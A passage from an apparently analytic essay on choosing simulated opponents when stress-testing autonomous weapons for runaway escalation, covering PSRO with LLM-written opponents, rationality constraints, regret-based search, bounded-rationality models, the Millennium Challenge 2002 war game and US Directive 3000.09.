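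Hennes and colleagues replace reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each new opponent as a computer program. The model receives the rules and either the code of the current opponents or a description of them. In some versions, it also receives the program's results and revises the program. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) likewise replaces neural networks with programs in the PSRO loop.

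These are some of the results against the 43 hand-written programs after 20 rounds:

| Method | Average result per game | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, repeated revision, sees opponents' code | +160 | 38 |
| Language model, evolutionary search | +51 | 25 |
| Language model, no information about opponents | +135 | 614 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |

The third row shows the player from the start of this section that looked strong on average. When the language model had no information about its opponents, it wrote programs that did well against most of the 43 opponents but had a serious weakness.

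Hennes and colleagues also noticed overfitting to the newest opponent. The meta-strategy often puts nearly all its weight on the latest policy, since that policy was trained to beat the rest. If the prompt includes only opponents above a minimum weight, it may contain just one. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the language model then writes a program that beats this opponent but does badly against others. Including the five opponents with the most weight, even if some had little weight, generally worked better.

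Another advantage of programs is that testers can read them. One of the best rock-paper-scissors programs combines 32 predictors with a model of how its opponent is predicting its moves. If a program like this provoked a weapon into a runaway, engineers could find the rule responsible and judge whether a real adversary might use it.

### Limits

PSRO's results depend heavily on how good the best responses are. In Leduc poker, the language model's evolutionary search lost 4.4 points to its worst opponent, repeated revision lost 9.8, and programs written in a single attempt lost 19.6. PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4. In rock-paper-scissors, it did worse than a player choosing at random, who breaks even on average against anyone. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact best responses so that poor training can't distort its comparison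 of solvers. Testers of a weapon won't be able to do this, and if their training is weak, the loop may stop because training hasn't produced a better opponent, even though one exists.

The starting set can decide which failures the loop reaches, especially in general-sum games. In the earlier example, the system chooses between answering a shot with a full salvo and answering with a radio warning. If the system starts with the salvo and the opponent starts by holding fire, neither side can gain by changing, so the loop stops at once. No opponent in the population shoots, and a failure search with these opponents finds nothing. If the system starts with the radio warning instead, the opponent's best response is to fire. The loop adds that policy and then stops, because the system can't do better than its radio warning.

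Both outcomes are equilibria, and the starting policies alone determine which one the loop finds. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, researchers could list every equilibrium of the payoff table and train a response to each, but this takes more computing power and few have explored it. This approach wouldn't help in the first case, because the table there has only one entry.

The salvo example also illustrates a gap that Lanctot and colleagues identify in double oracle, even for zero-sum games. Policies trained only against equilibrium play get no training in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. If nobody shoots in training, a trained policy's behavior after a shot is close to arbitrary, and that behavior is what an escalation test examines.

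Lanctot and colleagues address this by giving every policy a minimum weight. With their setting of 0.4 and ten policies, each gets at least 4 percent of the weight. This brings neglected policies back into training but can't add behavior that no policy in the population has. Testers who want to know what happens after the first shot need a starting set that includes an opponent that shoots.

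## Ways to keep modeled opponents plausible

A set of test opponents needs at least one that shoots, but an opponent that shoots at everything, regardless of the harm to itself, will cause failures that no real adversary would cause. Testers therefore search only for *plausible* opponents, meaning those that satisfy a stated condition of realism. Any such condition can also exclude an opponent that the system will actually face.

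Take an opponent that can hold, probe or strike:

| Opponent's action | Cost to the system | Payoff to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 2 |
| Probe | 3 | 3 |
| Strike | 10 | −5 |

A worst-case search picks the strike because it harms the system most, while an opponent that cares only about its own payoff picks the probe. Whether the failure caused by the strike is realistic depends on what the real adversary wants, how well it reasons, and what it expects the system to do.

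### Likelihood, physical limits and recorded behavior

One way to keep a modeled opponent plausible is to require that its actions be likely enough under a model of behavior. Adaptive stress testing does this by penalizing unlikely actions, which steers the search away from movements that people almost never make. But likely behavior can still produce useless failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the standard search on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. A pedestrian caused each of the 25 failures it found, typically by moving too close to a car that had already stopped. When they also rewarded the search for failures unlike its earlier ones, 10 of 25 failures involved mistakes by a car, such as braking too little or following too closely.

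A likelihood condition can remove real failures too, such as those caused by the earlier hostile maneuver with five unlikely steps.

Testers can instead limit what the opponent is physically able to do. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, trained a lead car to make the car behind crash into it. They tested two driving programs, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The lead car's acceleration limits stayed the same, but its speed limits varied:

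| Lead car's permitted speed | Collisions, imitation program | Collisions, reinforcement learning program |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

These are averages per training run of 2,500 episodes. The reinforcement learning program crashed only when the lead car could go faster than 30 m/s. The higher limit of 35 m/s (126 km/h) is legal on many European highways, so testers who capped the lead car at 30 m/s would have missed a real failure.

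The imitation program crashed less often when the lead car's top speed was raised, although the lead car could still do everything it could do before. Wider limits can only add possible failures, but they also give the search more to explore, so it may find fewer of them. Kuutti and colleagues also found that each training run tended to settle on a single way of causing crashes, which could differ greatly between runs.

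A third option is to learn plausible behavior from recordings. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called NADE in which the surrounding cars follow a probability model of human driving, and one occasionally tries to cause a crash. This removes most behavior that no driver shows, but also any real behavior missing from the recordings, which is a serious problem when the system being tested is a weapon. Recordings of an adversary's system come mostly from peacetime, when it holds back or probes. A model trained on them would give a strike almost no probability, even if the adversary had programmed its system to strike in a war.

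### Who is to blame

Many failures in driving tests are the other party's fault. Kuutti and colleagues criticize an earlier test in which the adversary simply drove into the tested car from behind at high speed. To exclude such cases, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. Under these rules, a driver is responsible for an accident if it didn't respond properly once the situation became dangerous. For two cars in one lane, danger begins when the gap falls below a minimum distance d. If the rear car doesn't speed up before it starts braking,

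d = v₁ρ + v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂),

or zero if that is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, b₁ is the braking that the rules require of the rear car, and b₂ is the hardest braking the front car may use.

Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the tested car had broken the rules in more than a set fraction of time steps. Most of the collisions found without this condition weren't the car's fault. Adding it produced collisions in which the car had always behaved improperly, in most cases for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one, sensor noise led the car to keep driving as a pedestrian walked out in front of it. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations* (2020) applies a similar idea by rewarding the attacker for crashes that are the tested car's responsibility and penalizing it for crashes that are the attacker's.

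Whether a car breaks the rules depends on the settings. If the rear car is traveling at 30 m/s, the front car at 20 m/s, and both brake at 7 m/s², the minimum safe distance d is about 36 meters if the rear car responds instantly and 51 meters if it needs half a second. A car that follows at 40 meters without braking is within the rules under the first setting but soon breaks them under the second.

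Blame is also a poor way to decide which escalation failures to keep. If the opponent fires first in the earlier runaway between the 1.2 system and the 1.5 opponent, testers who blame whoever fired first would discard the failure, even though engineers could prevent it by cutting the system's multiplier to 0.6.

### Regret

*Regret* measures how much better another policy would have done in the same situation. For a system with policy π facing an opponent μ,

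regret(π, μ) = max u(π′, μ) − u(π, μ),

where u is the system's score and the maximum is over every policy π′ that the system could have. The runaway above has high regret because a calmer policy avoids it. The unavoidable crash with a car that swerves into the lane too late has none.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built this measure into a training method called PAIRED. One agent, the protagonist, learns to solve mazes that an adversary designs. An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure could put the goal out of reach. PAIRED therefore adds a second solver, the antagonist, and scores the adversary by the antagonist's result minus the protagonist's. An impossible maze then scores zero, so the adversary has to design mazes that are hard but solvable.

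Dennis and colleagues also prove that if successes and failures differ clearly enough in reward, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret will do so too.

In the hold-probe-strike example, suppose the best alternative system would lose 1 to a probe and 10 to a strike. The system's regret is then 2 against the probe and 0 against the strike, so a search for the highest regret picks the probe. That result is useful to engineers, who can't fix the damage from a strike. But a commander deciding whether to field the weapon would also want to know that no version of it withstands a strike.

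Testers usually can't compute the best alternative policy, so they have to train an antagonist to approximate it. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that PAIRED stalls if the antagonist stops improving. In a failure search, a weak antagonist makes avoidable failures look unavoidable, because it fails too.

Estimated regret can also be high when the protagonist is no worse than the antagonist. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and both policies succeed half the time by luck, then over four runs each, the antagonist's best score averages 0.94 and the protagonist's average score is 0.5. The estimated regret is 0.44, although neither policy is better. Testers can check a suspected failure by running both policies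 again and comparing their averages.

Regret doesn't measure the opponent's motives either. An opponent can produce high regret by cooperating with the antagonist and sabotaging the game when it plays the system under test.

### Opponents that act in their own interest

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines *self-sabotage* as behavior that goes against an agent's own incentive in the game because the search rewards the agent for something else.

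One example is a small cooperative game in which both players receive the same score. The system chooses A or B, and its partner has an action E that gives both players −1 whatever the system does. An adversary trained only to lower the system's score always plays E. No change to the system would improve the score against this adversary, so the engineers learn nothing from the test.

Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be *rational* in a specific sense: its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the other player could have. For a failure search against a system with policy π, the problem becomes

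minimize u(π, μ) over μ, subject to μ ∈ BR(π′) for some system policy π′,

where BR(π′) is the set of the opponent's best responses to π′. In the example, E is never a best response, so the constraint excludes it. If the system plays A, the adversary now plays D, which is the right action for a partner that expects B. The system can improve by playing B more often. The only equilibrium is for it to choose A and B equally often, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

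The policy π′ doesn't have to be the system's real policy, so the constraint allows an opponent that is *mistaken* about the system. This matters for escalation. In the earlier salvo example, an opponent might fire because it expects only a radio warning. The constraint keeps this opponent, so the search finds the runaway escalation.

The game of chicken, which Lauffer and colleagues also test, has the same structure. The system's payoff comes first:

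| System | Opponent yields | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An adversary trained only to harm the system always drives on. Requiring the adversary to act rationally doesn't change this when the system yields, because driving on is then its best response. The rationality constraint also doesn't exclude the worst-case opponent in a zero-sum game, where anything that harms the system helps the opponent.

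The table leaves out the payoffs that determine whether the constraint excludes the strike in the hold-probe-strike example. The constraint would allow the strike if striking gained the opponent 5 against a system that surrendered when hit, because an opponent that expected a surrender might strike. It would exclude the strike if striking lost the opponent 5 against every possible system.

#### Rational policy gradient

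It is hard to search directly for policies that are best responses to something. The method that Lauffer and colleagues developed, *rational policy gradient*, divides the work between two agents. Against a fixed system, it works as follows:

1. The adversary trains in a copy of the game, where another agent, the *manipulator*, takes the system's place. The adversary tries only to maximize its own reward.
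2. The manipulator estimates how a change in its own play would alter what the adversary learns next. It then changes its play so that the adversary learns behavior that harms the real system.
3. The adversary also plays some of its training games with the real system. Otherwise it might do badly in the test only because it had never met such a partner.
4. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and test the adversary against the system.

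The adversary never gets a reward for causing harm. The manipulator can cause harm only by giving it a reason to behave that way.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, a system trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy and 4.6 when paired with a rational adversary. The system had learned to rely on the cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. Another cook could sensibly have the same habit as the adversary, so this weakness is worth fixing.

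A second experiment used a game in which two agents collect colored coins without seeing each other and score if their colors match. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is a match:

| How the system trained | Score in training | With an unconstrained adversary | With a rational adversary | With a rational adversary that maximizes regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
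| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that maximizes regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unconstrained adversary picked up no coins, so every system scored zero and the test couldn't distinguish the robust systems from the brittle one. The plain rational adversary nearly missed the weakness of the system that had trained with copies of itself. The adversary that also maximized regret found it, perhaps because maximizing regret required play that another partner could handle but the system couldn't.

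Self-sabotage can also distort opponent populations. In one Overcooked kitchen, a method that rewards policies for being incompatible produced policies that scored 240 with their own partners but 1.25 with partners from other pairs. The policies were blocking unfamiliar partners by standing in front of the plate dispenser, which made the population look diverse. With the rationality constraint, policies also scored 240 with partners from other pairs, which suggests that this kitchen has little room for real diversity.

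#### What the constraint gets wrong

The condition excludes partners that accept even a small loss. In another of the paper's cooperative games, one of the partner's actions always earns 1, while two others earn 0.9 or 0 depending on what the system does, so the condition allows only the first. A partner that settled for 0.9 out of habit could still leave the system with nothing, but the search would exclude that partner.

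The condition also doesn't restrict what an opponent would do in situations that don't arise against π′. An opponent that keeps the peace but would answer any shot with a ruinous all-out attack can count as rational, because it can be a best response to a system that never shoots and so never triggers the attack. This may be useful when testing weapons, since real militaries make such threats.

The method also has practical limits. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training reaches truly rational policies, and in their diversity experiments the manipulators made training about three times slower. Their experiments used cooperative games and small payoff tables in which everybody's payoffs were known. Weapon testers would have to guess what the adversary wants, and a wrong guess could exclude the opponent they need to test against.

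### An opponent that values harm

Adversaries in a war usually do want to hurt the other side, so testers can add the system's losses to the opponent's payoff with a weight w. In the example, holding is then worth 2, probing 3 + 3w and striking −5 + 10w. Striking beats probing when

−5 + 10w > 3 + 3w, or w > 8/7.

The opponent probes at a weight of 1.1 and strikes at 1.2. Testers seldom know an adversary's motives that precisely, so they should run the search on both sides of such a threshold.

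Doreste and colleagues trained a hostile highway car with a reward of this kind. The car earned points for driving fast and keeping to the right lane, and more for getting close to the tested car and causing a crash. The researchers wanted the points for speed and lane position to discourage crashes that the tested car couldn't avoid. But they removed the usual collision penalty from the hostile car's reward, so it lost no points directly for wrecking itself. This is like raising the opponent's payoff for a strike because the search would otherwise avoid it.

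In tests by Doreste and colleagues, a car almost never crashed when it drove behind a rule-based car, but it crashed in 39 percent of episodes behind a car that acted at random and in 95 percent behind a hostile one. After further training against the hostile car, it stopped crashing, but only by slowing to the minimum speed. The researchers acknowledge that such hostile behavior may be unlikely on a real road. If so, the further training would have made the car worse to fix a failure that was unlikely to occur.

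### Opponents with limited reasoning

Real opponents may not find their best response. *Level-k* reasoning models this with a sequence of policies. A level-0 player follows a simple baseline, and each higher-level player plays a best response to the level directly below. This excludes opponents above level 0 that play at random. If testers stop at a low level, it also excludes opponents that plan further ahead.

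The choice of level-0 baseline can determine the result, just as the choice of starting policies can in PSRO. For example, if testers use the salvo system as level 0, the level-1 opponent never shoots.

Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, studied how to play against an opponent whose level is unknown. Two pursuers chased an evader across a grid with obstacles that often hid it. The evader's level, from 0 to 8, stayed fixed throughout the chase. The pursuers had nine pretrained policies, each trained against one of those levels, and could switch between them at every step.

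A policy selector trained only to win outscored two classifiers that guessed the evader's level from its behavior and used the matching policy. One classifier was trained on chases with fixed policies, and the other on chases in which its own guesses determined the policy. The selector scored 11.2 percent higher than the better classifier and 19.8 percent higher than the other.

Late in a chase, the selector chose the policy matched to the evader's true level no more often than random choice would have. When the pursuers used the matching policies from the start, they won 32 percent more often, on average, than with the others. But each policy had learned to play from the start of a chase, and switching to it partway through led to situations it hadn't trained for. When the researchers revealed the evader's true level during a chase and switched to the matching policy, the pursuers did worse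 the later the switch came. After a long enough delay, they did worse than with the selector, which never learned the level.

If a weapon guesses what kind of adversary it faces and changes its behavior accordingly, testers searching for failures need to run the whole weapon, including the switching, against every level of adversary, rather than test each response only against its intended opponent.

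*Quantal response* is a smoother model of limited reasoning, in which an opponent makes small mistakes often and costly ones rarely. It chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(a′)),

where u(a) is its payoff, the sum is over all its actions a′, and λ is a *rationality parameter*. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In the example:

| λ | Hold | Probe | Strike |
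|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 40.5% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.02% |

Unlike the rationality constraint, quantal response never rules out the strike. But if the opponent makes 20 independent choices, the chance of at least one strike is about 88 percent at λ = 0.2 and half a percent at λ = 1. A tester could make the same strike seem very likely or negligible just by changing λ. Testers should therefore treat λ as an assumption, vary it, and report the failure rate for each value. They have to fix the scale of the payoffs first, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

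### Mixing an observed opponent with a worst-case one

Testers may not want to trust their observations of an adversary completely. As a compromise, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the *restricted Nash response*, which is the player's equilibrium strategy in a game where the opponent follows a fixed model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this game as starting with a weighted coin toss whose result only the opponent sees.

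If the model in rock-paper-scissors is an opponent that always plays rock, the solution has three stages:

| Probability p of the model | Player's strategy | Average gain against the model | Average loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

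Compared with always playing paper, the middle strategy gives up a third of the gain and avoids two-thirds of the possible loss. The trade-off can be even better in larger games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports that some values of p greatly reduce a player's exploitability while only slightly reducing its gains against the model. However, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) warns that the method needs many observations and sometimes overfits the model. Testers may have very few observations of an adversary's weapon.

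Researchers designed the method to choose a player's strategy, but testers can use its mixed opponent against a fixed system. If the system fails in 1 percent of encounters with the observed opponent and 60 percent with the worst one, its failure rate against the mixture with p = 0.9 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 percent. The mixture gives less weight to failures caused by the free opponent but doesn't exclude them, so that opponent still needs realistic limits. Since p is a guess, testers should also report the two failure rates separately.

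Testers must also decide how often the opponent chooses at random between following the model and playing freely. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses a version that mixes the two at every decision instead of once per game. If the opponent follows the model with probability p = 0.9 and chooses once per encounter, it has a 10 percent chance of being free to carry out a five-step hostile maneuver from start to finish. If it chooses again at each step, and the model never makes any of those moves, the chance of completing the maneuver is at most 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Testers looking for deliberate provocation should therefore have the opponent choose once per encounter.

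## Which opponents a test should count

A failure search may produce a list of runaway sequences, some against opponents that resemble the adversary and some against opponents nobody has seen. Officials then have to decide which failures should keep a weapon out of service. They could count every failure, including those against the worst opponent the search can find, or only those against opponents that could exist. Both options have serious arguments behind them, but both arguments depend on a premise that is hard to defend.

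### The case for the worst opponent

The argument for counting the worst-case opponent, the one that does the system the most harm, runs as follows:

1. Testers don't know what policy the real opponent will use.
2. The opponent adapts, so it will look for weaknesses.
3. Once the system is in service, the opponent will find the weaknesses that exist.
4. Officials should therefore clear a system only if it is safe against the worst opponent.

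Testers usually know more about the adversary than the argument assumes. They may know the range of its missiles and have some intelligence about its doctrine. This knowledge rules out some of the policies the adversary might follow, but the remaining ones may still include some that cause a runaway.

Adaptation also may not lead toward a runaway, because an adversary adapts to pursue its own goals, and a war that ruins both sides may not be one of them. However, it can set off a runaway by accident while pursuing another goal. For example, an adversary that discovers that radar locks make a drone waste its missiles will lock on more often, and may not know how the drone responds to the tenth lock.

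The attack on KataGo is evidence both for and against the claim that opponents find weaknesses. The researchers needed a copy of the program to find the ring attack, and a rival military wouldn't have a copy of the weapon unless it captured or stole one. But once the attack was found, people could use it without a computer's help. Secrecy can delay the discovery of a weakness, but after one search succeeds, others can exploit what it found.

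The final step of the argument is the weakest. If opponents may do anything, every system and every human crew fails against at least one of them. Keeping the new weapon out of service then leaves in place an older system or a crew that also fails. A defender of the argument could compare the new system's worst case with that of whatever it would replace, or could count only opponents that the adversary's hardware can support. I think the second answer is sensible, but it gives up the claim that every opponent counts, so testers must again decide which ones do.

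In practice, officials can clear a system only against the worst opponent that testers have found, because a search gives only a lower bound on how badly an opponent could make the system fail.

### The case for plausible opponents

The opposing argument is that testers should count only opponents that could exist. Almost any system fails against some opponent. Repairing a failure reduces performance and takes attention, with no benefit if only an impossible opponent could cause that failure.

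If a system answers with 0.6 times its opponent's action, and hardware limits the adversary to a multiplier of 1.5, no opponent with a fixed multiplier can drive the system into a runaway. A critic could cite this system against the premise. But the system may lose the fight because it answers every attack with a weaker one. If officials also count defeat as a failure, they will probably find an opponent that defeats it, so the premise would still hold.

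Repairing a failure can make a system worse at its task, as with the simulated car that learned to avoid a hostile driver by slowing to the minimum speed. US policy accounts for the same trade-off in weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives," and specifies that this doesn't mean a weapon that never engages a target.

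Some repairs improve a system's performance under other conditions. The walking robot that trained against three adversaries was also better at handling altered friction, which no adversary had caused. But engineers can't assume this will happen, so they need to measure performance before and after each repair.

The argument also depends on testers being able to tell which opponents could exist, a premise its defenders may leave unstated. I find this premise the hardest to accept. An opponent trained by a search is already a working program. However odd it looks, it could exist if the adversary's hardware could run it and the adversary might have a reason to. Testers can use physical limits to rule out opponents with some confidence, but they should be much less confident when they rely on motives. In the earlier example, a small change in how much an opponent valued harm turned a probe into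 a strike.

Both arguments, in their more careful forms, count an opponent that certainly could exist and ignore one that physically couldn't. They disagree about the opponents in between, and the size of the possible harm matters there. Let q be the chance that the system meets an opponent that triggers a certain failure, H the harm if it does, and C the full cost of a repair, including lost performance. If the repair works, it is worth making when

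qH > C.

If a runaway would do 100,000 times as much harm as the repair costs, the repair is worthwhile even at a q of 1 in 50,000. If the failure would lose one drone worth 20 times the cost of the repair, the repair is worthwhile only if q exceeds 5 percent. The worst-case argument is therefore much stronger for failures that could start a war than for those that lose equipment. Testers should also estimate q assuming that the adversary knows about the weakness, since an adversary that learns of it may exploit it.

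### Reporting several sets of opponents

Testers can avoid choosing between the two views by reporting results for several stated sets of opponents and drawing no single verdict. For the system with a multiplier of 1.2, a report might look like this, with level 10 again counting as a failure:

| Opponents included | Their multipliers | Failures found | Fastest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior recorded in peacetime | 0.3 to 0.8 | None | None |
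| Behavior that analysts expect in a war | 0.3 to 1.0 | Above 0.83 | Round 13 |
| Anything the hardware allows | 0.3 to 1.5 | Above 0.83 | Round 4 |

A commander can learn more from this table than from a pass-or-fail result. The system seems safe on a peacetime patrol, but in a war its operators may have between 4 and 13 rounds to step in.

Somebody still has to approve or reject the weapon, but the officials responsible for weighing the harm of a war against the cost of a repair can then make that decision, instead of the engineers who chose the simulator's settings. The officials can also attach conditions, such as allowing the weapon to fire by itself only on peacetime patrols.

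A more worrying objection is that a program's managers can advertise the most flattering of several results. Testers can reduce this risk by writing down the sets of opponents, and which set governs each use, before the search begins. Even then, the real opponent may be in none of the sets. A hurried reader could also easily take an accurate finding, such as "no failure in peacetime behavior," to mean that the system is safe.

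### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, shows how hard it can be to agree on which opponents are realistic. US Joint Forces Command ran the game in the summer of 2002 to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. It was set in 2007 and combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the opposing side, and his missile attack sank much of the American side's fleet. The group controlling the exercise then restored most of the lost ships, and the game continued under tighter limits.

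Van Riper set out his objections days after the exercise in a secret report, since declassified in part, the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). It also records the organizers' reasons for several of the limits:

| Limit on Red | Organizers' reason, as Van Riper reported it |
|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue's forces as they deployed to the Gulf | Blue couldn't adjust its orders during that interval |
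| No major attacks at night unless Blue acted first | Blue had too few staff to play around the clock |
| From July 29, the exercise director guided Red's forces directly | Blue hadn't met the conditions for its landing, and the simulation had to match live events |

Van Riper thought that after July 29 Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy" commander. He also objected that Blue had weapons still in development, while Red was limited to equipment it could reasonably be expected to own by 2007. Blue fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than would have been available even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defense.

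The organizers' reasons are mostly about running an exercise, and they are reasonable for that purpose, since live troops can't wait for a simulated fleet to be rebuilt. But a staff shortage isn't evidence that a real enemy would stay quiet at night.

The sinking itself was open to a better objection. Examiners later found that a fault in the linked simulations had kept some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, so some of Red's hits might have been impossible against real ships. A retired naval officer, who had judged the original damage, reviewed the results and removed every hit by an air-launched missile. This saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

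That check is a good model for testers. It removed the disputed advantage completely, which was generous to Blue, and the disaster still happened. At most one of the losses was an invented failure caused by this fault. But the check didn't settle every dispute about realism. For example, the rule that let Blue deploy without interference kept Red from mining the route, but it also started the fleet inside the Gulf, where Red could probably reach it more easily.

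The control group counted four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper called this number "re-engineered" because the group had based it on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. Restoring the fleet was sensible because it got more use out of the exercise, just as a failure search continues after its first failure. But if anyone judged the concept by the smaller number, replacing the simulated losses with it was a mistake. The exercise's analysis plan counted revising the concept as a success, so the organizers did not need to treat the sinking as an embarrassment.

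Van Riper had a grievance, but others support his main complaint. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained Red's free play to give Blue a win. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, report that teachers use the game as an example of how not to run one, though Gary Anderson was on the red team.

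Evaluators who counted only the worst opponent would have stopped at the sinking and demanded a new concept. If they counted only plausible opponents, they would have had to decide whether Van Riper's attack was plausible, and the people best placed to decide were running the exercise he had just disrupted. A report with several sets of opponents could have separately given the losses as simulated, the losses without air-launched missiles, and the results of the later play under the organizers' limits.

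### Spirals and deterrence

Choosing opponents can be just as hard when none of them is extreme. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the *spiral model*, both sides mainly want security. Each arms itself out of fear, the other takes this as hostility, and threats make matters worse. In the *deterrence model*, one side is an aggressor that sees restraint as weakness, so firmness holds it back and concessions encourage it. Jervis argued that neither model fits every conflict and the right response depends heavily on what the other side intends.

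A simulated opponent can follow either model. A *fearful* opponent answers with 0.7 times the system's last action. A *probing* opponent looks at how strongly the system answered its own last action. If the answer was less than 1.4 times as strong, it raises its next action by half, and otherwise it halves it. Engineers who have the probing opponent in mind may raise the system's multiplier from 1.2 to 1.5:

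| System's multiplier | Against the fearful opponent | Against the probing opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | × 0.84 a round, dies down | × 1.5 a round, passes 10 in round 6 |
| 1.5 | × 1.05 a round, passes 10 in round 48 | × 0.5 a round, dies down |

The change fixes one failure and causes another. It also makes the remaining failure harder to see, because the level is only about 2.7 after 20 rounds against the fearful opponent.

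If a test counts both opponents, each system has a worst-case failure probability of 1, so the worst-case rule gives officials no reason to prefer either system. They could compare how quickly the systems fail, but operators might not notice the slower failure. Asking which opponent is plausible doesn't help much either, because governments have often disagreed for decades about whether a rival was frightened or aggressive. Reporting both results at least shows officials that their choice depends on a guess about the adversary's intentions.

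Engineers might try to avoid the choice with a system that answers with 1.5 when the opponent's action is stronger than its previous one, and with 1.2 otherwise. This works against both opponents when nothing goes wrong. The fearful opponent's actions shrink by 16 percent each round. The probing opponent's actions rise by half in one round and halve in the next, so they shrink by a quarter every two rounds.

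But a single sensor error can undo it. If the error makes the fearful opponent overreact once, the system answers with 1.5. The opponent's next action is then 1.05 times its last. Because that is another increase, the system answers with 1.5 again, and the exchange keeps growing after the error has gone. Each side is responding to a threat that started as a mistake, much as in Jervis's spiral. Testers would find this failure only if they included the fearful opponent in the search and let the search disturb that opponent.

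### What official rules ask for

US rules lean toward counting plausible opponents but don't specify how to identify them. Under the original 2012 text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, testing and other measures would "ensure" that autonomous weapons work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries." Under the 2023 revision, these measures are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons do so against adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." Scharre (2023) calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure." The revision also narrows the set of opponents by adding the phrase about countermeasures, which the directive's glossary doesn't define.

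The 2023 text isn't entirely consistent, because its section on testing still refers to ensuring performance against adaptive adversaries but omits the words "realistic and practicable." The section also requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," which could include a runaway interaction between two systems.

For weapons that need approval from senior officials, the Department of Defense requires a new review if the countermeasures it expects differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. This rule is useful because it ties the approval to a stated set of opponents. But the rule depends on what officials expect, so a surprise countermeasure wouldn't trigger a review until somebody noticed it. Some defensive weapons, including supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden large-scale attacks, don't need the senior review but still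 have to be tested.

The directive's definition of an *unintended engagement* could miss a runaway escalation. It covers unacceptable collateral damage and force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target, but two drones that exchange ever larger salvos might hit only intended targets. A more relevant clause requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator.

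These requirements may already be out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still quoted the 2023 wording in March 2026. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. It also ordered annual reviews of the directive, which had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The department could use the annual reviews to add new opponents to its tests.

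The US Defense Department's instruction on modeling and simulation, 5000.61, defines *validation* as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. Testers can compare a simulated missile's speed and range with intelligence on the real missile, but they have far less evidence about the rule the adversary's software uses to decide when to fire. A threat model may therefore be validated for testing whether a ship can stop a missile but not for testing what provokes the launch. Testers looking for runaways need to state which of these uses the validation covers.

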